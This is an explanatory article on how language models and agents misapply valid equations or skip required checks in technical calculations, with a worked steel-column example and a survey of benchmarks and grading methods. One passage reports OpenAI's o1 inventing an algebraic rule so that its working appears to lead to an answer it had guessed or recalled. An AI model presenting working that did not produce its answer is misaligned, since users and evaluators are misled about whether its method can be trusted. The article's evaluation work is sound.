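# Semantic hallucination in LLM agents: wrong equations and missing steps in technical work

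## A correct-looking calculation that is wrong

Semantic hallucination occurs when an AI language model answers a technical problem fluently and with a plausible procedure, but uses an equation that does not apply or omits a required step. Every fact in such an answer can be true, with a real equation, accurate material properties and correct multiplication. The name is not settled, since "hallucination" more often means an invented fact, and many researchers who study this failure use other terms. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, start from the same concern that careful arithmetic does not make a calculation fit to hand to an engineer.

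### Language models, agents and workflows

A large language model is an AI model that has learned from a great deal of text how to write, translate and summarise it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a neural network whenever the output is off, so the network learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An engineer who writes a column-design program can include a line that checks the column's proportions against the limits of the formula, and the program will run that check every time. A language model has no such line, so its answer may or may not include the check.

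An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools, running code and reading the results. Software called scaffolding connects the model to the tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines an agent as making plans and working with little or no human oversight.

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that estimates how likely a structural component is to fail. Separate agents define the problem, select a method, implement it and interpret the result. Ordinary solver code does the arithmetic, so no language model produces the final numbers. This guards against made-up figures but not against a wrong equation, because the solver computes whatever equation the earlier agents pass to it.

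### The conditions behind an equation

Most engineering equations are the end of a derivation, and they inherit whatever the derivation assumed. Columns are a good case. A column is a straight bar that carries a load along its length. A short, thick one fails when its material yields, meaning that it deforms permanently. A long, thin one bows sideways and gives way, or buckles, at a stress that the material could otherwise have borne. Euler's formula gives the buckling load of the long kind:

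P = π²EI/L²

Here E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length between pinned ends (ends that are free to rotate), and I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending.

The University of Washington's *Compression and Buckling* derives Euler's formula in a few lines. If the column bows sideways by a small distance v, the load P acts off-centre and produces a bending moment Pv. The elastic law of bending then gives an equation for the bowed shape, EI·v″ = −Pv, whose solutions are sine waves. The pins hold both ends in place, so a whole number n of half-waves has to fit into the length L, which requires √(P/EI)·L = nπ. The lowest such load has n = 1, and rearranging for P gives Euler's formula.

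The formula assumes that the column is perfectly straight, the load passes through the centre of the cross-section, the bending stays in one plane, and the material is uniform and linearly elastic. The error below comes from assuming linear elasticity, which fails as the metal approaches yield and stress is no longer proportional to strain. The formula doesn't include the material's strength, so it gives a load even for a column that would yield well before reaching it.

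An applicability condition is the range or assumption under which an equation is valid. For Euler's formula, engineers state it in terms of slenderness, the length divided by the radius of gyration r = √(I/A), where A is the area of the cross-section. (For ends that are not pinned, an adjusted "effective" length replaces L.) The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Analysis of Simple Columns* (1986), a chapter of a stress-analysis manual, gives both the formula and its limit:

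(L/r)c = π√(2E/σY)

where σY is the yield stress, standing in for a constant that strictly comes from tests. Above this slenderness, Euler's formula applies. Below it, one option is Johnson's formula, a parabola that joins the Euler curve smoothly at the limit:

P = A·σY·[1 − (L/r)² / (2(L/r)c²)]

*Lecture 42* of a mechanics of materials course (Pribe, 2019) gives both formulas, with the same limit between them. This limit is the slenderness at which the stress from Euler's formula equals half the yield stress.

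### The column

The following example was constructed for illustration. A solid round steel column, pinned at both ends, has a diameter of 50 mm and a length of 1.0 m. The steel has a stiffness of 200 GPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa. At what load does the column fail? A semantically hallucinated answer might run like this:

1. For a solid round section, I = πd⁴/64 = π × 50⁴/64 ≈ 306,800 mm⁴.
2. Both ends are pinned, so the effective length is the full length, 1,000 mm.
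3. By Euler's formula, P = π²EI/L² = π² × 200,000 × 306,800 / 1,000² ≈ 605,600 N.
4. The column fails at about 606 kN.

The arithmetic is right. The units also work out, since N/mm² × mm⁴ ÷ mm² gives N. The treatment of the ends is correct. The layout is the one a textbook would use, with the section property first, then the formula, the substitution and the result.

The calculation is wrong because the column is too stocky for Euler's formula. The radius of gyration of a solid round bar is a quarter of its diameter, here 12.5 mm, so the slenderness is 1,000/12.5 = 80. For this steel, Euler's formula applies only above a slenderness of π√(2 × 200,000/250), or about 126. Johnson's formula, which applies below that limit, gives a stress of 250 × [1 − 80²/(2 × 125.7²)] ≈ 199 MPa, or a load of about 391 kN over an area of 1,963 mm². The Euler answer is about 55% too high.

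An expert might still catch the error, because the problem supplied a yield stress that the answer never used. Dividing 606 kN by the area gives 308 MPa, which is above the steel's yield stress of 250 MPa. But the answer doesn't include that division, so the reader would have to think of doing it.

### Two faults in one answer

This calculation has two different faults. Using Euler's formula for this column is a misapplied equation, meaning a real equation used where its conditions do not hold. Never calculating the slenderness is an omitted step.

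The wrong equation and the missing check can each occur alone. If the same column were 2.0 m long, its slenderness would be 160, well within Euler's range. The same four lines of working would then give about 151 kN, which is correct, but only by luck, because the check would still be missing. A model could also calculate the slenderness of 80 and the limit of 126, print both, and still use Euler's formula. A grader who looks only at the final number would pass the 2.0 m answer and learn nothing about the method.

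Competent engineers routinely make this check. In a worked problem from the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory, the solver finds that a steel bar has a slenderness ratio of 203, compares this with 120, and only then applies Euler's formula. As a rule of thumb, steel columns with a ratio above 120 count as long without further checking, while those below it need to be compared with the limit itself. A column at 80 is well below 120, so it needs that comparison.

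Other fields have longer lists of such steps. In *TPS-CalcBench*, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) study hand calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. One standard task is to estimate the heating at the point where the oncoming air comes to rest against the vehicle, using a formula called the Fay–Riddell correlation. The engineer has to identify the flow regime, decide whether the wall surface speeds up chemical reactions in the hot gas, apply a correction for those reactions, keep the units consistent across seven parameters, and check that the result makes sense for the altitude and speed. According to the paper, missing any one of these steps gives a wrong answer that a grader who sees only the final number could accept.

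The column problem is easy by current standards, and the best models would probably get it right. Yang and Wang gave 13 models 52 standard, single-topic mechanics problems; 11 models solved at least 45, and four solved all 52. The scores of 14 models ranged from 0 to 25 on 25 harder problems, which couple two regimes, such as elastic and plastic behaviour, that textbook shortcuts treat separately. Most wrong answers from models in the middle of that range were recognisable textbook shortcuts. Applying Euler's formula to a stocky column is the same kind of error, but simple enough to check by hand.

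### Reference calculations

To call the model's answer of 606 kN wrong, we need to compare it with a reference calculation, which is a solution that experts or trusted software have worked out and checked. Here the reference is the Johnson result, together with the slenderness check that justifies using the Johnson formula.

Researchers build their references in several ways:

- Yang and Wang solve every problem with two independent numerical methods and keep it only if all the numerical answers agree to one part in a million. For three of their five families of harder problems they also run a third-party structural program, OpenSees.
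- *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) takes the textbook solution as its reference for simple beams and requires agreement within 1%. For frames and trusses, where a textbook solution is complicated or does not exist, the reference is a separate model in the commercial program ANSYS, with a tolerance of 2–3%.
- In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), language models proposed solvers and answers, but a human expert re-derived the computation for each admitted problem before the team froze its value.

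A reference also requires a complete problem. Zheng and colleagues accept a problem only if a solver can answer it from the stated data alone and an expert has confirmed a single definite answer. Without the yield stress, the column problem would fail this test, since neither the limit nor Johnson's formula could produce a number.

Even then, the 391 kN reference value is approximate. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory says that formulas for short columns are fitted to test data and lack the theoretical basis of Euler's formula, and it often prefers other curves to Johnson's. A different curve would change the 391 kN somewhat, but 606 kN would still be wrong because the entire cross-section reaches its yield stress at about 491 kN. Engineering experts often disagree over the last few per cent of the right answer while agreeing that a particular answer is wrong.

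### Why the failure matters

The text of the wrong answer contains no error message, expression of doubt, strange number or other sign that it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider a plausible but physically unjustified answer more dangerous than a refusal, because after a refusal the engineer at least knows to look elsewhere.

Later steps then use this number. Suppose a designer divides the 606 kN by a safety factor of 1.5 and permits a load of 404 kN. The column fails at about 391 kN, below the permitted load. The wrong equation has used up the entire safety margin, which was meant to cover uncertainty in loads and materials.

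A workflow can make the original choice even harder to notice. In the running example from Jeon and colleagues, the user asks for a steel column to be analyzed with Euler's formula. The agents turn the request into a structured specification, write and run the code, and report a failure probability of about 1 in 258. They rate the reliability as moderate, compare it with a target from the European design code, and add three caveats, about the approximation method, possible correlation between the variables, and the statistical model of the load. None concerns whether Euler's formula applies. The specification gives neither the cross-sectional area nor the yield stress, so it doesn't contain enough information to check. However, the second moment of area matches that of a solid bar 100 mm square, which at the stated length of 3 m would have a slenderness of about 104, below the threshold of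 120 under which the check is necessary. If the bar were made of 250 MPa steel, Euler's formula would overstate its strength by about 11%, and the true failure probability would be higher than the one reported.

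## How it differs from factual hallucination and other errors

A reader who doubted the 606 kN answer would not find the fault by looking up Euler's formula or redoing the arithmetic, because any mechanics textbook gives the same formula and a calculator would return the same result.

### What exposes each error

A factual hallucination is a stated fact, source, value or entity that is false or invented. A reader can catch it by looking it up, without following the calculation. An arithmetic slip is a mistake in carrying out a suitable method, and a reader can catch it by rerunning the calculation. A semantic hallucination passes both checks. To catch it, a reader has to know the correct method for the problem or have a reference calculation from someone who does.

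The two kinds of error overlap somewhat, because applicability conditions are facts too. The slenderness limit appears in the same textbooks as Euler's formula. But a lookup normally starts from something in the answer, such as a number or a title, and the column answer never mentions slenderness.

Two variations on the column example, also constructed for illustration, are easy to classify. If the answer had 70 GPa for the stiffness of steel, which is roughly the value for aluminium, the wrong constant would be a factual hallucination, because anyone could find the error in a handbook. If 50⁴ were calculated as 625,000 instead of 6,250,000, giving a load of 61 kN, that would be an arithmetic error, which rerunning the calculation would catch.

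Other wrong constants are harder to classify. If the 2.0 m version of the column has a rigidly fixed base and a free top, its effective length is twice its actual length, so the buckling load drops to a quarter of the pinned value, from about 151 kN to 38 kN. An answer that multiplies the length by 1 instead of 2 uses a real factor, which textbooks list for pinned ends. A lookup would confirm the factor, but the answer is a semantic hallucination because it applies that factor to the wrong kind of column.

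Invented equations are borderline as well. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), a set of physics problems for testing language models, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o needed the imaginary part of a quantity k and wrote:

k = √(ωσ) ≈ √(ωσ) · (1/√2 + i/√2)

This step multiplies a real number by the bracket, which equals √i, for no reason. The benchmark paper calls this an arithmetical hallucination. Rejecting it takes no knowledge of physics, since with ωσ = 1 the left side is 1 and the right side is about 0.71 + 0.71i. It is therefore one of the errors that a rerun exposes. If the model had attributed the relation to a named law that does not exist, a lookup would have exposed the error.

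In the same paper, OpenAI's o1 correctly found that the product (1 + γ₅)(1 − γ₅) is zero, where γ₅ is a matrix used in particle physics. This would have made its whole expression zero, so it made up a rule that the matrices had to stay separate. The expression was already incorrect, and the made-up rule let the model reach the correct solution, which it had guessed or recalled. Rerunning that line in an algebra program would give zero and expose the problem, but comparing the final result with the reference would not.

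*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes the fifth case. An agent had to write code for a published model of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, trapped at defects in a material. Heating the material repairs some defects and releases their tritium, so the equation needs a term for that release. The agent left the term out, and its code overestimated the trapped tritium. The paper that published the model had omitted the same term. Checking the code against that paper would therefore have confirmed the wrong equation, and only someone who knew the physics could have noticed the missing term. This omitted step is a semantic hallucination, even though the agent copied its source faithfully.

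### Names in use

Searches of the web and of preprints found no paper that uses "semantic hallucination" for a misapplied equation or a missing step. The tritium paper comes closest, describing hallucinations as "semantically wrong implementations" that are valid as code and plausible in context. However, it also uses "hallucination" for a second error, in which the agent made up some of the measurements it had to read off a graph. This is a factual hallucination, because comparing the numbers with the graph would expose it.

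Urgun and Arı (2025), in *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, gave four models 1,200 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They use "semantic hallucination" in a different sense, to mean a rule or pattern that the model invents, such as "size decreasing" for a row in which every shape has the same size. A reader can refute such a claim by looking at the puzzle. One of their results is still relevant to misapplied equations. On a single attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B averaged more than 8 out of 10 for the quality of their written reasoning but solved under a third of the puzzles, while GPT-4.1 Mini averaged about 3 out of 10 and solved 47%. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to judge an answer by how orderly its explanation looks.

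Most researchers use broader categories. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, divide hallucinations by their source. Data-driven hallucinations come from flawed, biased or missing knowledge that the model acquired in training. Reasoning-driven hallucinations come from failures while the model is producing the answer, such as a break in a chain of logic. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-level mathematics problems, 1,946 of 1,985 wrong answers were reasoning errors, or about 98%. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the share was 88.9% of 3,499 errors. (The paper prints 19 as the number of factual errors on MATH-500, which leaves 20 wrong answers unaccounted for. The figure may be a misprint for 39.)

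These counts suggest that wrong facts cause few of the errors in mathematical work. They don't show how many of the 1,946 answers used the wrong method, because dividing errors only into factual and reasoning errors means counting arithmetic slips as reasoning errors.

Zeng and colleagues also define their two sources mathematically, and the definition classifies some errors differently from how a human reader would:

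‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

Here u* is the meaning of the correct answer, u is the meaning of the model's answer, and E[u] is the average of u over all the answers the model might give to the same prompt. The first term on the right, the data-driven part, measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second term, the reasoning-driven part, measures how far this particular answer is from the average.

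Suppose the failure load represents the meaning of the answer. A model that gives 606 kN on every attempt has an average of 606 kN, so its whole error of 215 kN is data-driven and none is reasoning-driven. If the model gives 606 kN half the time and the correct 391 kN otherwise, the average is 498.5 kN, and the error in a 606 kN answer splits into 107.5 kN of each type. The formula separates consistent errors from erratic ones. If a model misapplies Euler's formula every time, its error counts as purely data-driven, though a person reading its working would probably call it a reasoning error.

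*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, comes closer with the term "procedural hallucination", which it uses when every statement in an answer is true but the model got there through flawed reasoning or without proper evidence. This fits the pinned 2.0 m column, for which the unchecked formula happened to give the correct 151 kN. It does not fit the 1.0 m column, because "the column fails at about 606 kN" is false. Under the survey's formal definitions, an answer to a factual question is a factual hallucination if it contains even one false statement. The survey also has a class for errors in logical reasoning that could include the 606 kN answer, so the harmful version of the mistake has no clear place in its classification.

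The formal definition of procedural hallucination is also stricter than the description in words. It requires that nothing in the training data supports any of the answer's statements. Textbooks that derive Euler's formula are presumably in the training data of every large model, so even the 2.0 m answer would not count as a procedural hallucination under this definition.

Of all these schemes, the one in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), comes closest to covering omitted steps. They define hallucination in agents broadly, to include "fictitious or erroneous operations" at any stage of the work, and divide it into errors in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. Reasoning hallucinations are plans that seem plausible but are logically flawed or unsupported. One cause is what they call sub-intention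 omission, in which the agent misses an essential task when it breaks a goal into smaller ones. An agent makes this error if it divides the column problem into "find the section property" and "calculate the buckling load", with no task for checking the slenderness.

The most similar name is "semantic illusion", which Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026). The term comes from psychology, where the standard example is that many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues look for the same pattern in models by repeating a failed question with different wording, instructions and randomness settings, none of which adds a hint. If any version gets the correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently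 had access to the knowledge. If every version gets a wrong answer with no expression of doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If every version fails but the model expresses doubt in at least one, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

They applied this test to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions. With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When some of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Seven existing methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations.

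A semantic hallucination could be either a semantic illusion or a confabulation. If the model checks the slenderness and switches to Johnson's formula in at least one rewording of the column problem, the original error was a semantic illusion. If it confidently uses Euler's formula in every version, the error was a confabulation. Versions that mention slenderness don't count, because they give a hint. Kim and colleagues used only factual questions, so their percentages don't measure how misapplied equations would divide between the two.

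### The dispute over the word

Some researchers would not call the column error a hallucination. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents that operate websites and other software, distinguishes hallucinated actions from merely wrong ones. A hallucinated action, such as clicking a button that isn't on the page, results from made-up or misread information about the agent's instructions, past actions or surroundings. An action that fails because the agent lacks domain knowledge or plans badly is wrong but not hallucinated. By this definition, using Euler's formula for a stocky column is an ordinary error, though it might be a hallucination if the agent had ignored an instruction to check the column's slenderness.

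A narrow definition is useful because the two problems may need opposite remedies. Zhang and colleagues argue that further training or added outside knowledge often fails to keep an agent faithful to the context it is given, and can make the problem worse by encouraging the agent to rely on what it already knows. But a model that doesn't know the limits of Euler's formula needs outside knowledge.

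"Hallucination" can also be used so broadly that it just means "error". Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports a formal definition under which a model hallucinates whenever its output differs from the one correct output. That includes the slip in 50⁴. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025) shows how such broad use can mislead. One of its agents compared policy goals with outcomes using averages over time, when the fluctuations called for a measure such as the standard deviation. The paper calls this a hallucination, then notes that many models' hallucination rates have fallen below 1%, which "might be acceptable in many cases". Such rates usually come from tests of factual claims or of faithfulness to a source document, so they are weak evidence that an agent will choose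 the right statistic.

The case for using "hallucination" in the wider sense is that an invented reference and a misapplied equation both appear in fluent prose with no sign of doubt, and a reader who trusts one will probably trust the other. Kim and colleagues define hallucination as confident incorrectness for this reason. They reject fluency as the criterion because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. The tritium paper calls plausible but wrong code the most dangerous category of failure in scientific software.

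A defender of the narrow use of "hallucination" could reply that people make confident mistakes too, and nobody says an engineer who picked the wrong formula was hallucinating.

Researchers are unlikely to agree soon on how to use the term "hallucination". Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Nineteen said that the most important dimension of hallucination is whether the model lacks a fact or misapplies it.

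Using "hallucination" in the wider sense seems reasonable in a warning to users, who need to check both facts and methods. The case for the narrower sense is stronger in measurement, because people can easily mistake a single "hallucination rate" based on facts for a result about methods.

### Why factual tests do not measure it

The best-known current example of such a rate comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics to test whether models recall facts and recognise the gaps in their own knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

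incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined, so correct answers don't count. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8 has a rate of 12/20, or 60%. A model that answers only 10 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 83 has a rate of 7/90, or about 8%. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know, and a model can lower it by declining more often.

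Rates differ widely between leading models. In late October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

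GPT-6.2 Astra's higher hallucination rate is not evidence that it misapplies equations five times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon. The November article also placed OpenAI first on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks written by specialists in science and engineering, and second on CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics reasoning. Carbon had taken first place on Terminal-Bench-Science in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), despite guessing more often than Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 8%, but that figure is not evidence that it can design a column correctly.

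A factual question doesn't require the model to choose a method. A model could earn full marks for stating Euler's formula, its slenderness limit and Johnson's formula, yet leave out the slenderness check when asked for a failure load. The test also rewards a model for declining to answer when it can't recall a fact. In the column answer, the model can recall every fact it uses, so nothing prompts it to decline. Factual knowledge still matters, since a model that has never encountered Johnson's formula is unlikely to apply it. Poor recall is therefore a warning sign, though a model with good recall may still fail to apply the facts.

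Artificial Analysis scores the two abilities separately in its overall ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 15% of the total score to AA-Omniscience, with accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components, and another 10% to the physics test CritPt v2. The physics test is much closer to the column problem, but only the final function, expression or number is graded, so a wrong method that happened to give the correct result would go undetected.

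## Measuring answers against a reference calculation

A grader who looks only at the final number can miss a faulty method, as the 2.0 m column showed. For TPS-CalcBench, Zheng and colleagues built 420 self-contained heat-shield problems and verified the reference solutions. They extract the number and unit from each model's answer, compute the error, and then grade the method separately.

### Building the problems

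All 420 problems come from one graduate textbook, Anderson's *Hypersonic and High-Temperature Gas Dynamics*. The easiest 170 need a single formula, while the hardest 50 need iteration or coupled equations.

Software first pulled 4,560 candidate passages out of the book. Many weren't problems. Some were ordinary discussion that contained numbers, and in others the software had mistaken equation numbers or graph labels for data. Removing duplicates and running automatic checks left 1,930 candidates, and expert reviewers rejected 770 of these. The most common faults were ambiguous wording and missing data, but about a fifth of the rejected problems had an incorrect reference solution. Three reviewers then cut the remaining 1,160 to 420 in final checks.

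This filtering affects the results. Zheng and colleagues also ran the same models on an earlier set of 810 problems, which still included faulty ones. All six models in the comparison got lower method scores on the earlier set, by 1.6 to 6.6 points out of 100. GPT-5.1 rose from fourth on the earlier set to second on the final one.

### From free text to an error band

Models answer in free text, so a program has to find the result in it. Zheng and colleagues use pattern matching, with a language model as a fallback. They treat equivalent units, such as Pa and N/m², as the same. If the unit is wrong, they record that separately and leave the numerical score alone. They then compute:

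relative error = |model's value − reference value| / |reference value|

An answer with an error under 1% counts as exact and earns full credit. From 1% to 10% the answer is "acceptable" and earns 0.7, and from 10% to 50% it is "order-correct" and earns 0.3. At 50% or more it is wrong and earns nothing.

By this scale, the column answer of 606 kN is wrong, because it is 55% above the reference value of 391 kN. But the size of the error depends on the length of the column. Let x be the square of the column's slenderness divided by the square of the limiting slenderness. Euler's stress divided by Johnson's is then:

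1 / (2x − x²)

This ratio falls to 1 as x rises to 1, since the two curves meet at the limit. For the same 50 mm steel bar, the results are:

| Length | Euler stress | Johnson stress | Relative error | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 308.4 MPa | 199.3 MPa | 55% | Wrong |
| 1.2 m | 214.2 MPa | 177.0 MPa | 21% | Order-correct |
| 1.4 m | 157.4 MPa | 150.7 MPa | 4.4% | Acceptable |
| 1.5 m | 137.1 MPa | 136.0 MPa | 0.8% | Exact |

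Every row contains the same mistake, since all four columns have a slenderness below the limit of 126. At 1.5 m the slenderness is 120, and the answer from the wrong formula gets full credit.

An error of 0.8% in a column's strength is harmless, but the score could mislead a reader. A model that gets full marks at 1.5 m could use the same four lines of working at 1.0 m and overstate the strength by half.

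A looser tolerance lets more of these answers pass. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) allows a 5% error on the numerical answers to 1,340 college-level problems in materials science. At that tolerance, Euler's formula would pass for this bar at lengths of about 1.39 m or more, compared with 1.49 m at 1%. *MatSciBench* also sorts errors by type, but only for answers with an incorrect final result, so it would miss the errors in an answer that was right by luck.

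### Grading the method

Zheng and colleagues asked what a senior engineer would check before trusting a junior colleague's calculation. From this they derived eight dimensions, each with a weight:

| Dimension | What the grader looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | The correct governing equations | 0.20 |
| Parameter identification | All given values read correctly and used | 0.15 |
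| Unit consistency | One consistent system of units throughout | 0.15 |
| Calculation accuracy | Correct arithmetic and algebra | 0.15 |
| Physical plausibility | Reasonable intermediate and final values | 0.10 |
| Assumption justification | Key assumptions stated and justified | 0.05 |
| Result interpretation | The physical meaning of the result | 0.10 |
| Presentation clarity | A logical, readable layout | 0.10 |

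An answer gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each dimension. With s for the points and w for the weight, the method score out of 100 is:

method score = 100 × Σ w·s/2

Formula selection has the largest weight because careful arithmetic can't make up for a wrong equation, but that weight is only a fifth of the total. An answer that uses the wrong equation and is otherwise perfect scores 80, and Zheng and colleagues count any score of at least 70 as a good method. An answer that also got zero for physical plausibility would score exactly 70 and still pass.

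A strict grader might also mark down the 1.5 m column answer for never using the yield stress, which could lose it a point for parameters, and for stating no assumptions. With those deductions, it scores 67.5 and fails. Whether the answer passes therefore depends on how many times the grader deducts points for the same mistake.

Conversely, an answer with the right equation, values, units and arithmetic scores only 65 if it gets no points for plausibility, assumptions, interpretation and presentation. A low method score is therefore weak evidence of a misapplied equation. Failing any answer that gets zero for formula selection, whatever its total, would help.

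Zheng and colleagues also sort the errors into six classes: formula, parameters, units, arithmetic, physical plausibility and hallucination. A formula error is either a wrong governing equation or a violated applicability condition, so it is nearly the same as a misapplied equation. They reserve "hallucination" for invented formulas, constants and physical laws. No class is specifically for omitted steps, although "missing derivation" is among the labels the grader gave.

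Formula selection was the most common label, at about 18% of the total. Hallucinations made up about 14%, and missing derivations about 9%. The labels also cover answers whose numbers were far off, so the 18% doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that a substantial fraction of numerically close answers rest on incorrect equations.

### What the models scored

The following table gives the outcome scores for six of the 12 models with full results, as percentages of the 420 problems:

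| Model | Under 1% | 1–10% | 10–50% | 50% and over, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 29.0 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| GLM-5 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.1 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6 | 28.3 | 14.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 52.1 |

GPT-5.2 gave no usable answer to 5% of the problems, which accounts for about half of its figure in the last column. Its average method score was 87.9, the highest of any model. Nearly every model scored lowest on stating and justifying assumptions, where GPT-5.2 averaged 1.63 out of 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.91. This weakness also matters for misapplied equations, because an engineer who states that a column is slender enough for Euler's formula has a reason to check that it is.

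Zheng and colleagues then cross the two scores. A good number is one within 10% of the reference, and a good method is one that scores at least 70. These figures are percentages of the items that the grader scored:

| Result | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good number, good method | 68.4 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 55.7 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
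| Good number, poor method | 12.6 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| Poor number, good method | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| Both poor | 12.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 69.1 |

For each model, between 10% and 14% of items had a good number but a poor method. The models differed much more when only items with a good number were counted. Among those, the method was poor in 16% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. A correct number is therefore much less reassuring when it comes from a weak model than from a strong one.

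The outcome and the method are statistically related, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as independent. GPT-5.2 used a good method on 84% of the items where its numerical answer was good, but on only 33% of those where it was poor. The two scores still disagree often enough that an evaluator needs both.

Because of the cut-off at 70, the row for a good number and a poor method leaves out answers whose only fault was the equation and may include some that used the right equation but explained little, so it is not a count of misapplied equations.

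### How far to trust the method scores

Zheng and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as the judge to grade other models' answers. They gave it the problem, the reference solution, the model's answer and examples of each score. To check the judge, a human expert graded 62 answers, and they measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for formula selection and 0.68 for physical plausibility, where the judge's scores were also slightly too high. The human and the judge ranked the six models in this sample in nearly the same order.

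Those figures are acceptable, though 62 answers is a small sample for eight dimensions and several kinds of task. In an earlier trial on three answers, the judge's scores averaged 92.4 and the human's 65.1. The reported average human score for presentation in that trial was 2.22 on a scale that stops at 2, so at least one of the trial's figures is wrong. Zheng and colleagues improved the examples and instructions before running the full test. They estimate that the final average scores could be off by 3 to 5 points.

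A bigger problem is that a length limit cut off many of the judgments. It cut off 160 of 400 judgments for GPT-5.2 and 190 of 410 for Claude Opus 4.5. These incomplete judgments have an overall score but no scores for each dimension and usually no error labels. The 18% share for formula selection therefore comes from the judgments that finished.

The problems also all come from one book, which Zheng and colleagues used in Chinese translation, so a model's familiarity with that book or with Chinese could affect its score. The models tested are now about a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The method of cross-tabulating outcome and process would work just as well on those newer models.

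### Medical calculators

There is more evidence from medicine. Doctors use standard formulas and scoring systems, known as medical calculators, to estimate things like kidney function or the risk of a stroke. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 55 of these calculators. The model gets a patient's notes and a question, and must find the right values in the notes and compute the result. The current version has 20 questions for each calculator, or 1,100 in total, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models.

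MedCalc-Bench grades only the final answer, which has to match exactly for scoring systems that add up points and be within 5% for equations.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, regraded this test step by step. An LLM judge checked the formula, the values taken from the notes, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a case counted as correct only if all four were right. Under this rule, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

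Wang and colleagues also replaced the 5% tolerance with a much stricter one, which depends on the number of decimal places in the answer. An answer with two decimal places has to be within 0.005 of the reference. Some of the drop may therefore come from answers that used sound methods but fell outside the stricter tolerance.

One of their cases shows how a wrong equation can pass. High blood sugar lowers the measured concentration of sodium in the blood, and doctors correct for this. A patient had a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, and the question asked for the correction published by Hillier in 1999:

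127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction of 100. The result is only 1.3% too low, so the original test marked it correct.

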